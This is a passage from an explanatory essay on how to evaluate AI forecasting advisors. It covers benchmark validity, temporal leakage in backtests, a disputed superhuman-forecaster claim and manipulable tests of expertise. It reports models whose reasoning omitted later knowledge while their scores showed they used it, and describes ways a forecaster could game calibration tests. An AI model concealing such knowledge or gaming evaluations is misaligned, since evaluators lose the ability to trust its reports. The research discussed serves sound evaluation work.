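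All four dates turned out to be later than the institute's announcement of likely parity in July 2026. But unlike the baseline models, the leading system searched for news and combined several models.

### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Campbell and Fiske's remedy is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulate all the correlations. Suppose a tester scores fifty AI advisors on politics and on trade, using both yes-or-no and numeric questions. The correlations in this table are invented.

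| | Politics, yes/no | Trade, yes/no | Politics, numeric | Trade, numeric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, yes/no | (0.85) | | | |
| Trade, yes/no | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| Politics, numeric | 0.30 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Trade, numeric | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.65 | (0.80) |

The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, the correlations between two batches of the same kind of question. They are high, so luck isn't the main problem here.

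The correlations between two measurements of the same skill are 0.30 for politics and 0.35 for trade. Campbell and Fiske require these to be clearly above zero as evidence of convergent validity, meaning that different methods measure the same skill. They should also exceed 0.20, the correlation between measurements that share neither skill nor method, and they do. Ideally they would also exceed 0.70 and 0.65, the correlations between different skills measured the same way, but they are far lower. An advisor with a good record on yes-or-no questions about politics is probably good at yes-or-no questions in general, and the manager has little reason to prefer it for estimating the size of a tariff.

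With more than two skills, the tester can also check whether the skills relate to each other in the same way under each method. Campbell and Fiske found that psychological tests rarely passed all these checks.

Researchers have recently begun to apply the checks to AI. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They labeled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. In a subset of benchmarks with mixed formats, sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. The effect of format was largest for benchmarks that use a language model to grade free-text answers. When the analysis used only two format categories, those benchmarks and all others, sharing a concept no longer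 predicted similar rankings.

Desai and colleagues also found that ranking models by accuracy on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, gives results closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

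These results don't carry over directly to forecasting, which was not among the concepts studied. Real events determine the scores in a forecasting tournament, so bias from a language model grader is a concern only when the manager compares the quality of written advice. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) relies mainly on human ratings of the models' behavior, because a language model grader may share the biases of the models it grades.

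A user can run a simpler version of the check on a single advisor. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes treating rewordings, translations and assigned personas as different methods of measuring the same model. If C's tariff forecast falls from 80% to 50% when the manager rephrases her question, C's score partly reflects the wording the testers happened to use.

### Reporting a range

A tester can score the same advisors by several methods, check whether their order stays the same, and report each advisor's range of ranks. A tester can do this with the spring data for eight bots that appear in both of Metaculus's published rankings. The table gives each bot's rank among the eight.

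| Bot | All questions, total | All questions, average | 99 shared with Pros, total | 99 shared with Pros, average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreeneiBot2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1–2 |
| Preseen-Atlas | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2–3 |
| SynapseSeer | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3–5 |
| Preseen-Chestnut | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1–5 |
| cassi | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4–6 |
| manticAI | 4 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 4–8 |
| jonahSingerbot | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4–8 |
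| mmBot | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7–8 |

GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas stay in the top three throughout. Preseen-Chestnut's place depends mainly on how Metaculus treats missing answers. The place of manticAI depends on which questions count, but this could be luck, since only a third of the questions are shared. A careful report would therefore give a confidence interval as well as the range of places.

The range is informative only if the methods are sensible and differ from one another. Adding an improper scoring rule would widen it without good reason. Adding a third version of the Brier score would make the ranking look more robust than it is. The tester should fix the list of methods before seeing results, to avoid choosing a method that favors a preferred advisor.

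Published scores often lack the details needed to compare them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) declines to combine results from different papers into one leaderboard. It cites an audit of 12 benchmark papers in which some did not report the harness and none of the eight papers about agents reported running costs.

### Choosing the rule that fits the decision

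The manager might object that she doesn't need a range, because she has one decision to make and can choose the rule that fits it. Suppose storing the part would cost her $35,000, and a tariff would cost her $100,000 if she had no stock. She should fill the warehouse if the probability of a tariff is above 35%. For this decision, only whether a forecast is above or below 35% matters.

The objection has a sound mathematical basis. A proper rule for yes-or-no questions amounts to a weighted average over all such thresholds. The Brier score weights them equally, while the log score gives extra weight to those near 0% and 100%, which is why the two rules ranked A and B differently on the ten deliveries. People should count on a delivery with a 90% chance of being on time only if their threshold is below 90%. B's forecast of 80% would therefore mislead people with thresholds between 80% and 90%,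 and A's forecast of 99% would mislead people with thresholds between 90% and 99%. A's band is slightly narrower, so A gets the better Brier score, but it is also closer to 100%, so A gets the worse log score. At a threshold of 35%, A and B would give identical advice because both forecasts are above it.

The manager could therefore use a rule that gives most weight to thresholds around 35%. This would settle which scoring rule to use, but not how to adjust for difficulty, weight linked questions or compare formats. It would also leave her with less evidence, because A and C were on the same side of 35% on two of the three questions they both answered. Only the supplier question, where A gave 40% and C gave 10%, would do much to distinguish them.

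The experiment by Turtel and colleagues gives another reason for caution. They trained one of their five versions on Beta(8,8), a rule that concentrates on probabilities near 50%. That version came last when they scored all five by Beta(8,8), whether they used single forecasts, medians or all the forecasts. The evidence is limited, because they trained that version only once and training a model with a rule is different from choosing one with it. Still, a rule that largely ignores most of the probability range can be a poor way to find the best forecaster, even within the part it emphasizes.

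The manager can include the rule centered on 35% among her methods. If A beats C under both that rule and the Brier score, she doesn't have to choose between the rules. If the rules disagree, she should follow the narrower one only if A and C have been on opposite sides of 35% often enough to rule out luck.

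## Records built or rescored after the outcomes are known

To give the manager a track record without making her wait, B's developer spent a weekend running the new model on 400 questions that had resolved during the past year. The developer let the model read only news from before each forecast date. Its average Brier score was 0.12, better than any score in her first table. With 400 questions, the standard error is about 0.01, so the score is unlikely to be luck.

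Evaluators use backtests like this because a new model has no live record, and its developer may replace it before it has one. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, consider live questions the ideal test, but these can take months or years to resolve, while a backtest gives a result at once. The danger is temporal leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the system. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the same leak will affect the new ones too.

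### How later information gets in

The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal the answers. In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 could have included this question because her death in 2022 had settled it. But a forecaster that knew the test was in 2025 could have answered correctly without knowing anything about her health. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer anyone could have confirmed by 2025 was No.

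Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage, and they found it in published datasets. One of these, from a 2024 study led by Danny Halawi, contained questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved that early only if the answer was Yes. Such questions made up at least 3.8% of that dataset and at least 10% of another. Testers can avoid the problem by using only questions for which they could have confirmed any possible answer by the time of the test.

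Questions written after the event contain other clues. One in Daily Oracle, the benchmark built from daily news, asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask this unless it had happened. Daily Oracle also includes altered versions of its questions with the opposite answer, but simple classifiers could still get more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in them.

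Search engines can also return information from after the forecast date, even when a tester limits the search to earlier pages. The engine may have the wrong date for a page, and websites often update pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to the first nine months of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize.

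Even correctly dated pages can distort a track record, because today's search engine selects which ones to show. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. If a government imposed a tariff in March, a search engine may now rank articles that predicted it above those that dismissed it. A model that reads the top results will then seem to have foreseen the tariff.

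Testers can filter out articles that mention later events, but this creates a new bias. The filter also removes the original versions of those articles, which may have pointed to the wrong answer and which a live forecaster would have had to deal with. An archive of pages as they stood on each date is safer if testers search it with a method that contains no hindsight, such as simple word matching, but such a search may find much less.

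Training cutoffs are also unreliable. Developers publish them to tell users when a model's information may be out of date, not to guarantee that its training data contains nothing later. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and normally said it was unaware of any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of 15 November. They concede that the answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. A model's release date is a much firmer limit, but if B's new model came out last month, a tester who relied on the release date would have to discard nearly all of the 400 questions.

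### Asking a model to forget

B's engineers might reply that they told the model to ignore anything it knew from after the forecast date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether such an instruction works, using nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. 201 of the questions had resolved before every model's cutoff, and 276 after every model's cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both sets.

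They did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap. It worked worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed only a third of the gap, compared with 91% for business. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress, which would make backtests of forecasts about subjects like tariffs less reliable.

Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the problem. In models trained to reason, 98.8% of the explanations contained no reference to later events. Yet these models had a larger gap in Brier score between old and new questions than the other models did (0.097 against 0.067).

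Metaculus forecasters, judged on their predictions from each question's first two weeks, scored about the same on both sets, with 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. The models averaged 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. This is strong evidence that the older questions weren't simply easier, but a model might still do better on them for a legitimate reason.

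### Skill, recency and leakage

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, divide what goes into a backtest score into three parts:

- skill, which the tester wants to measure
- recency, the legitimate advantage of knowing more about times close to the training cutoff
- leakage, the illegitimate advantage of having learned something about the outcomes

As time passes after the training cutoff of B's new model, its knowledge of the trade talks will become outdated and its forecasts will tend to get worse, even if its training data included none of the outcomes.

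This undermines the standard check for leakage, which compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie demonstrated the problem with five leading models and ForecastBench questions that had all resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorized the answers. When the researchers split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, four of the five did so much better on the earlier half that the check would have wrongly flagged them for leakage. Their advantage over the human crowd was as much as 0.061 larger in Brier score on the earlier half.

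The opposite mistake is possible too, because a model with similar scores before and after its cutoff may still have seen outcomes. Zhang and Stadie prove that a backtest's forecasts and outcomes can't by themselves show how much leakage there is. For questions from before the cutoff,

observed Brier score = honest Brier score − leakage

where the honest score is what the model would have got from legitimate information alone. The tester sees only the left-hand side. Any honest score between the observed one and 1, the worst possible, fits the data equally well, with leakage making up the difference.

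Suppose 300 of B's 400 questions resolved before the cutoff and the model averaged 0.11 on them. Leakage could have lowered that score by anything from 0 to 0.89. Even if we reasonably assume that the model would have done no worse than a forecaster who always says 50%, its score without leakage could be anywhere from 0.11, which is excellent, to 0.25, which is useless. Adding questions would make the 0.11 more precise but would not narrow this range.

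### Why a small leak matters

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves a forecast part of the way from its honest value to the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is 0 if the model extracts nothing from the leak and 1 if it knows the answer. The error shrinks to (1 − w) times its honest size. The Brier score squares the error, so it shrinks to (1 − w)² times its honest value. If the honest Brier score on a question is b, leakage improves it by

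b × (1 − (1 − w)²) = b × w(2 − w)

Take a tariff that did come into force, to which the model would honestly have given a 40% chance.

| w | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the maximum inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.360 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 0.292 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.176 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.090 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Half of the leaked signal produces three-quarters of the inflation. A 70% forecast also doesn't look like cheating, which is partly why leaks are hard to find by inspecting the answers.

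The formula also implies that leakage improves a model's score most on events it would otherwise have considered unlikely. If the model would have given 95% to the outcome that occurred, its Brier score would have been 0.0025 without leakage, which leaves almost no room for improvement. A contaminated backtest is therefore most misleading about how well a model predicts surprising events, which are often the ones people most want predicted.

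Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by deliberately leaking outcomes to a model. They further trained two copies of an open-weight model on the same 95 million tokens of text, which included between zero and 64 invented news stories about each forecasting question. The stories stated the outcomes for one copy, but the researchers removed the outcomes for the other. Without any stories, the two copies scored about the same. A single story improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 stories improved it by 0.063. With 64 stories, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula fitted most of the groups well but predicted too much inflation for the hardest questions. It also doesn't account for leaks that mislead a model.

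### Two ways to measure the leak

Measuring leakage requires something from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie offer two options.

The first is a reliably known cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should become outdated gradually, but memorized outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden worsening of scores there indicates leakage. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity. In the experiment with planted stories, the jump was 0.052 in the contaminated copy and only 0.012 in the clean one.

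The true inflation averaged only 0.024 per question, about half the jump. The jump was larger because 83% of the planted outcomes were No, so the contaminated copy learned to lean towards No in general, which hurt its scores after the cutoff. In other cases the jump may be too small, for example when an outcome was nearly certain before it became official. The method also measures leakage only near the cutoff.

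The second option is to use a comparison model that can't have seen any of the outcomes but whose scores would otherwise change over time in the same way as the tested model's. The tester subtracts the comparison model's change in score from the tested model's change, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose B's new model averaged 0.11 on the 300 questions from before its cutoff and 0.15 on the 100 from after it, a decline of 0.04. On the same questions, the comparison model goes from 0.15 to 0.17. Recency explains 0.02 of the decline in B's model and leakage the other 0.02, so without leakage B's model would have scored about 0.13 on the earlier questions.

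The comparison model has to be well matched to the model being tested. Zhang and Stadie checked five models that looked contaminated under the simple before-and-after test. None showed significant leakage when GPT-5 was the comparison, but the leakage estimate for one model rose to 0.055 with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. A weak model benefits little from recent knowledge, so subtracting its change leaves in the stronger model's benefit from that knowledge, which then looks like leakage.

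They also looked for jumps at the cutoffs of four leading models. In the first comparison, they found no significant jump. When they compared against forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made live, they found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), though only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff. The researchers describe the result as a sign of leakage at that boundary, not as an accusation against OpenAI.

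The negative results should not reassure the manager much. These tests could reliably detect only inflation of roughly 0.05 or more, while the scores of A, B and C in her first table differ by at most 0.04, so a leak too small to detect could still reverse her ranking. Her own estimate of 0.02 for B is also uncertain, because the standard error of B's change alone is 0.023 with 100 questions after the cutoff. She would do better to ignore the 300 earlier questions and use the 0.15 from the other 100, after leaving out any from the first month or two after the cutoff in case the cutoff date is wrong.

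Zhang and Stadie's argument also applies to the experiment on pretended ignorance, where the human scores ruled out harder questions as the cause of the decline, but not recency. The timing of the decline is better evidence. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 around its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's worsened by about 0.17 around its own cutoff, roughly four months later. Recency alone is unlikely to cause such large declines in accuracy at two different dates, each matching the model's cutoff.

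### The rechecking of a superhuman forecaster

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot that consisted of GPT-4o, a prompt and a news search. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, called it superhuman based on a backtest. They took GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff to be October 2023 and gave the bot 177 Metaculus questions about later events. The bot was 87.7% accurate, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd.

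That is a lead of about one question. The bot's original forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. The bot beat the crowd, with a score of 0.0934, only after Platt scaling, a correction for forecasts that are systematically too cautious or too confident. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* asks whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had received the same correction. FutureSearch sells AI forecasts and declares its conflict of interest, but the objection is sound. Even after the correction, the bot led by only 0.0018. If the bot and the crowd typically differed by ten percentage points, MacKay's test gives a standard error of up to 0.0075, about four times that lead.

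Other critics looked for leaks of later information into the bot's search results. The announcement was also posted on the forum LessWrong as *AI forecasting bots incoming*. A reader there tested one of the announcement's examples, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024, by searching Google for pages from before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 2024. The reader later found that the bot's code checked when a page was last modified, so it may have filtered out this article.

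Halawi's own dataset had contained some logical leakage. He ran the bot's code on 324 new questions that opened after November 2023, and the bot scored 0.195 while the crowd scored 0.141. He also found that GPT-4o could name the person who became speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of October 2023, the subject of a Metaculus question.

The new questions were harder, since the crowd did worse on them too, but the bot's score worsened much more. Its deficit of 0.054 is too large to blame on luck, because the standard error would be at most 0.014 even if the bot and the crowd typically differed by 25 points. Halawi published the result informally, and one LessWrong reader wanted someone else to repeat the test before trusting it. But any leak through the search engine would probably have helped the bot, so leakage is unlikely to explain its defeat.

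Some faults could be spotted without knowing the outcomes. Another reader asked the bot how likely Iran was to possess a nuclear weapon before 2030, before 2040 and before 2050, and it answered 35%, 30% and 30%. Anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040, so these probabilities can't all be right.

The claim was premature, but others soon made similar ones with better evidence. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested newer models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best ostensibly beat the crowd but were still significantly worse than experts. Alur and colleagues reported that Bridgewater's system had matched superforecasters in a backtest. They had also built a program to detect later information in the system's search results and tested the system on live markets. The live test had only 64 questions, too few to distinguish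 the system's accuracy from that of the market price, but none of the answers could have leaked.

### Grading vague predictions

The disputes over FiveThirtyNine concerned forecasts stated as probabilities, with clear outcomes. Grading predictions made in ordinary prose takes much more judgment, even when nobody disagrees about what happened.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) examined how well thoughtful people had predicted technology decades ahead. He asked the research firm Arb to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories, not for accurate predictions. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and graded hundreds of predictions. Most had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

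Karnofsky left ambiguous cases out of the hit rates. The last two columns show the rates if a grader counts those cases as wrong or as right.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | If ambiguous means wrong | If ambiguous means right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

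The choice of predictions matters even more. Asimov's hit rate rises to 73% for predictions strictly about technology, and to five out of six for difficult ones with a definite date. Individual grades also depend on interpretation. In 1964 Clarke predicted that people might be able to do business just as well from Tahiti as from London. Karnofsky lists this as correct, assuming Clarke meant something like a business call. If Clarke meant that distance would no longer affect anyone's work, the prediction was too optimistic.

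Karnofsky judged the overall record fine. Luu reached the opposite verdict in *Futurist predictions*. He took names from Wikipedia's list of futurists, and those he could score were right at most 10% of the time. The two mostly graded different people, so both could be right. But both discuss the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Karnofsky cites reviews that found Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 true or weakly true about as often as false or weakly false, and his predictions for 2019 false almost three times as often as true. Karnofsky calls this record something between mediocre and fine, while Luu puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

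Luu's figure comes from a list of 147 predictions that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited as 86% accurate. The 86% includes 115 predictions counted as correct and another 12 counted as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Without those 12, it would still be 78%, so most of the difference between Luu's figure and Diamandis's must come from how strictly the graders read the other predictions.

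Each grader also had a view that the verdict could support. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI might make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that nobody can see that far ahead. Luu was skeptical of current attempts to predict the distant future. These views could have affected hundreds of small judgments even if both graders were honest.

Even if people agreed on a hit rate, they could still disagree about whether the record is good, because some predictions are easier than others. Karnofsky admits that he had no benchmark for a good record, and that some of Heinlein's correct predictions were very obvious, such as that there would be no time travel. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, mostly for cautious bets against other people's bad predictions.

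The manager will have the same problem if she grades the written advice of A, B and C. Suppose A wrote in the spring that trade tensions were "likely to intensify". She could grade this as correct after a tariff, or after nothing more than some angry speeches. She can avoid most of this problem by asking the advisors for the probability of a specific event. For advice she already has, she could have two people grade each statement separately without seeing the advisors' names, and report how often the two disagreed.

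### Fixing the analysis in advance

Pre-registration, which means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results, would have helped with several of these disputes. Phan's team could have stated whether they would recalibrate the bot's forecasts, and whether they would also recalibrate the crowd's. Arb and Luu could each have published rules for ambiguous predictions before reading any.

FutureSearch describes a 2024 study, led by Philipp Schoenegger, that compared a group of language models with a human crowd on 31 questions and concluded that they were equally accurate. The study treated two forecasters as equal if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081, a margin that was not in its registered plan. By this standard, the human crowd, which scored 0.19, was also equal to someone who said 50% every time and scored 0.25.

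Zhang and Stadie's work shows that a plan helps even when researchers depart from it. They chose GPT-5 as their comparison model by a rule fixed in advance, so they couldn't pick whichever model gave the most striking result. They later limited the GPT-5.5 test to questions with horizons of 10 to 75 days and logged the change. The jump was 0.108 in the limited test and 0.078 in the planned one, so readers who distrust the change can use the planned figure.

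A registered plan can't remove outcomes from a model's training data or from search results. It also can't fix a bad method. The 0.081 margin that Schoenegger's team used would have been just as uninformative if they had registered it. A plan doesn't stop a developer from taking risky bets to top a benchmark or from copying published human forecasts. And it offers limited protection when the record is already famous, because someone who writes rules today for grading Kurzweil's predictions probably has some idea of which rules would favor him.

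B's developer could avoid leakage by publishing forecasts, as well as a plan, before the outcomes are known. It could post the new model's probabilities today for 100 questions that will resolve by February, along with the scoring rule and the sources that will settle each question. The manager would have to make this week's decision without the results, but she would have them before she next reorders the part.

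## How track records are gamed

Publishing forecasts before the outcomes keeps hindsight out of a record, but a developer can still arrange the forecasts to make the advisor look better than it is. Economists and statisticians have studied an extreme version of this problem since the 1990s, and have found that someone who knows nothing about a subject can pass many tests of expertise in it.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

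Suppose a tester fails any advisor whose average forecast is far from the share of events that happened. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe a way to pass. The advisor starts with 50%. After that it says 100% whenever its average forecast has been too low so far, and 0% whenever it has been too high.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Forecasts minus outcomes, running total |
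|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Yes | −0.5 |
| 2 | 100% | No | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0% | No | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0% | Yes | −0.5 |
| 5 | 100% | No | +0.5 |
| 6 | 0% | Yes | −0.5 |

The running total is always half a point from zero, so after 100 questions the average forecast will be within half a percentage point of the true frequency, whatever the outcomes. But the forecasts are terrible. Their average Brier score here is 0.71, while an advisor that always forecast 50% would get 0.25.

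A calibration test is harder to pass because it checks each forecast level separately. No fixed forecasting rule is guaranteed to pass, since an opponent who knows the rule and controls the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 points.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who draws its forecasts at random in the right way will be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. This is true even if an opponent who knows the method chooses the weather, as long as she can't see each draw in advance. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report.

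Hart found a short proof in 1995:

1. Treat forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker", who decides each day whether it rains. The forecaster may say only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and the game lasts a fixed number of days. The forecaster wants a small calibration error and the rainmaker wants a large one.
2. Suppose the rainmaker has to reveal her plan first, including the odds of any coins she will toss. The forecaster can then work out each day's probability of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%. Rounding adds an error of at most 5 points, and over enough days luck adds no more than another 5.
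3. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite game like this, where both players may randomize, a player loses nothing by having to commit to a strategy first. So if the forecaster can keep the error to 10 points against any plan it knows, some single randomized strategy keeps the expected error to 10 points against every plan, known or not.

The third step is surprising because its inference isn't valid in general. As Hart remarks, every child has a mother, but it doesn't follow that one woman is the mother of all children. The inference works here only because the game is finite and the players can randomize.

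The resulting strategy uses no knowledge of the weather, but it needs a long record. Hart shows that N³ questions are enough to guarantee an average calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 questions guarantee an error of at most 10 percentage points, and 8,000 guarantee at most 5. For a record of 300 questions, like A's, the guarantee is only about 15 points.

A developer who wants to look calibrated can simply forecast the base rate. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting each of 100 cardinals' chances of becoming pope at a conclave. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to the rest. This forecaster looks badly calibrated because 20% of the favorites won instead of 10%, but has a better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

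### Why stricter tests don't help

A tester could demand more than ordinary calibration, for example by checking forecasts made after rainy days separately from those made after dry days. But according to *Calibration*, a survey of this research by Foster and Vohra (2011), a forecaster who randomizes can eventually satisfy every such check that a computer program could carry out.

The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved a still more general result in 2003. It covers any test that meets two conditions:

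- it gives a verdict after a finite number of questions
- it is very likely to pass a forecaster who reports the true probabilities

An ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass it as reliably as one who knows the true probabilities. This follows from the same game argument. If Nature reveals its plan first, the forecaster can report the true probabilities and pass, so some randomized strategy passes against every plan. Olszewski and Sandroni's 2008 paper extends this to tests that can wait indefinitely before giving a verdict, if the tester uses only the outcomes and the forecasts made so far. Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the forecaster knows which tests are possible and how likely each one is, because a random choice among acceptable tests is itself an acceptable test.

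The second condition makes these tests weak. A tester who assumes nothing about the world must be ready to accept any theory that could be true, however strange. For the same reason, a good Brier score isn't enough to certify an advisor. The best possible score depends on how predictable the events were, which the tester doesn't know.

### Tests that are harder to fool

Researchers have avoided these results by dropping various assumptions. The test in Olszewski and Sandroni's *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009) requires the expert to provide a complete theory at the start. The theory must give a forecast after every possible sequence of earlier outcomes, and the test uses even the forecasts for sequences that never occur. It accepts the true theory with probability one, and every random method of choosing theories fails it on some sequences of outcomes. But Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim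 that an ignorant expert would probably fail, and they stop short of recommending the test.

People can rarely supply a complete theory, one that gives a forecast for every possible history. A frozen AI model comes close to being one, because a tester can give it invented news and record its forecasts. The manager could ask A how likely the tariff would be if the trade minister resigned, or if talks resumed. She couldn't test every history, but absurd answers would reveal a weakness that A's scored forecasts might not.

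*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) restricts what the expert may claim. The events must follow a pattern that someone could learn from data, and the expert must name a date by which he will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply. The resulting test passes an expert who knows the process and can't be manipulated by one who doesn't. Assuming a learnable pattern is reasonable for delivery times but doubtful for tariffs, which depend on a few people's decisions.

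Limits on computing power can also make a test harder to game. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which they thought probably can't be done efficiently. They conclude that people should be skeptical when a very complicated forecaster passes a simple test. That warning applies to large AI models judged by calibration charts, because the models are far more complicated than the charts.

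A customer can also test experts with payments and penalties. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) defines an expert as someone who can find things out, rather than someone who already knows the probabilities. In an example adapted from the paper, a tariff has a 75% chance under one theory and a 25% chance under a rival theory. An expert can carry out a study that points to the right theory 75% of the time. The customer pays the expert $375, asks which outcome is less likely, and charges the expert $800 if the outcome they name happens.

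Someone who considers the theories equally likely and can't do the study has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, so he expects to lose $25 and should refuse the contract. The study cuts the chance to 37.5%, so an expert who can do it for $50 expects to gain $25. But Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert will deter every charlatan. A charlatan who is wrongly sure of the outcome will sign. For an AI advisor, such a contract would mainly test the developer's confidence, since the developer would pay the penalty.

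### Setting two advisors against each other

Someone with two advisors has better options for testing them than someone with one. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) assumes that one of two experts knows the true probabilities, and shows how to find out which. The tester multiplies together the probabilities that each expert gave to what happened, then divides one expert's product by the other's to get the likelihood ratio, which the test uses to compare them.

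On the three questions that A and C both answered, A's product is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.224 and C's is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.090, a ratio of 2.5 in A's favor. This ratio is the head-to-head score in another form, since 100 times its natural logarithm is 91, the total of A's three head-to-head scores. The manager can therefore apply the test to any table of such scores.

The test reaches any desired level of confidence in a fixed number of questions, unless the ignorant expert's forecasts are close to the informed one's, in which case choosing the wrong expert does little harm. The test takes longer when the forecasts differ less. If the true probability is always 50% and the worse advisor always says 70%, the ratio typically reaches 20 to 1 after about 35 questions. If the worse advisor says 60%, it takes about 150. Luck can make either number much larger.

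*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) turns the ratio into a share of confidence. A's share is 0.224/(0.224 + 0.090), or 71%. The paper shows that this is essentially the only method that ignores the experts' names, rarely prefers the wrong expert, and credits the expert who gave the actual events a higher probability. The 71% only compares A with the other advisor, and is not the probability that A is a good one. If a fair coin decides whether it rains, a forecaster who always says 60% will beat one who always says 10%, although both are wrong.

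Feinberg and Stewart's *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008) proposes another comparison, called cross-calibration. The tester takes all the questions on which A said 30% and C said 80%, and checks how often the events happened. The frequency can't match both forecasts, so if such disagreements continue, at least one advisor must fail. An expert who knows the true probabilities always passes in the long run, while an ignorant rival fails in all but a narrow class of cases.

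This test needs much more data, because two advisors who each use ten forecast levels can produce 100 different pairs of forecasts. Even 300 shared questions would average only three per pair, and the advisors would nearly agree on most of them. The manager could use coarser groups, such as all questions on which A and C were at least 20 points apart.

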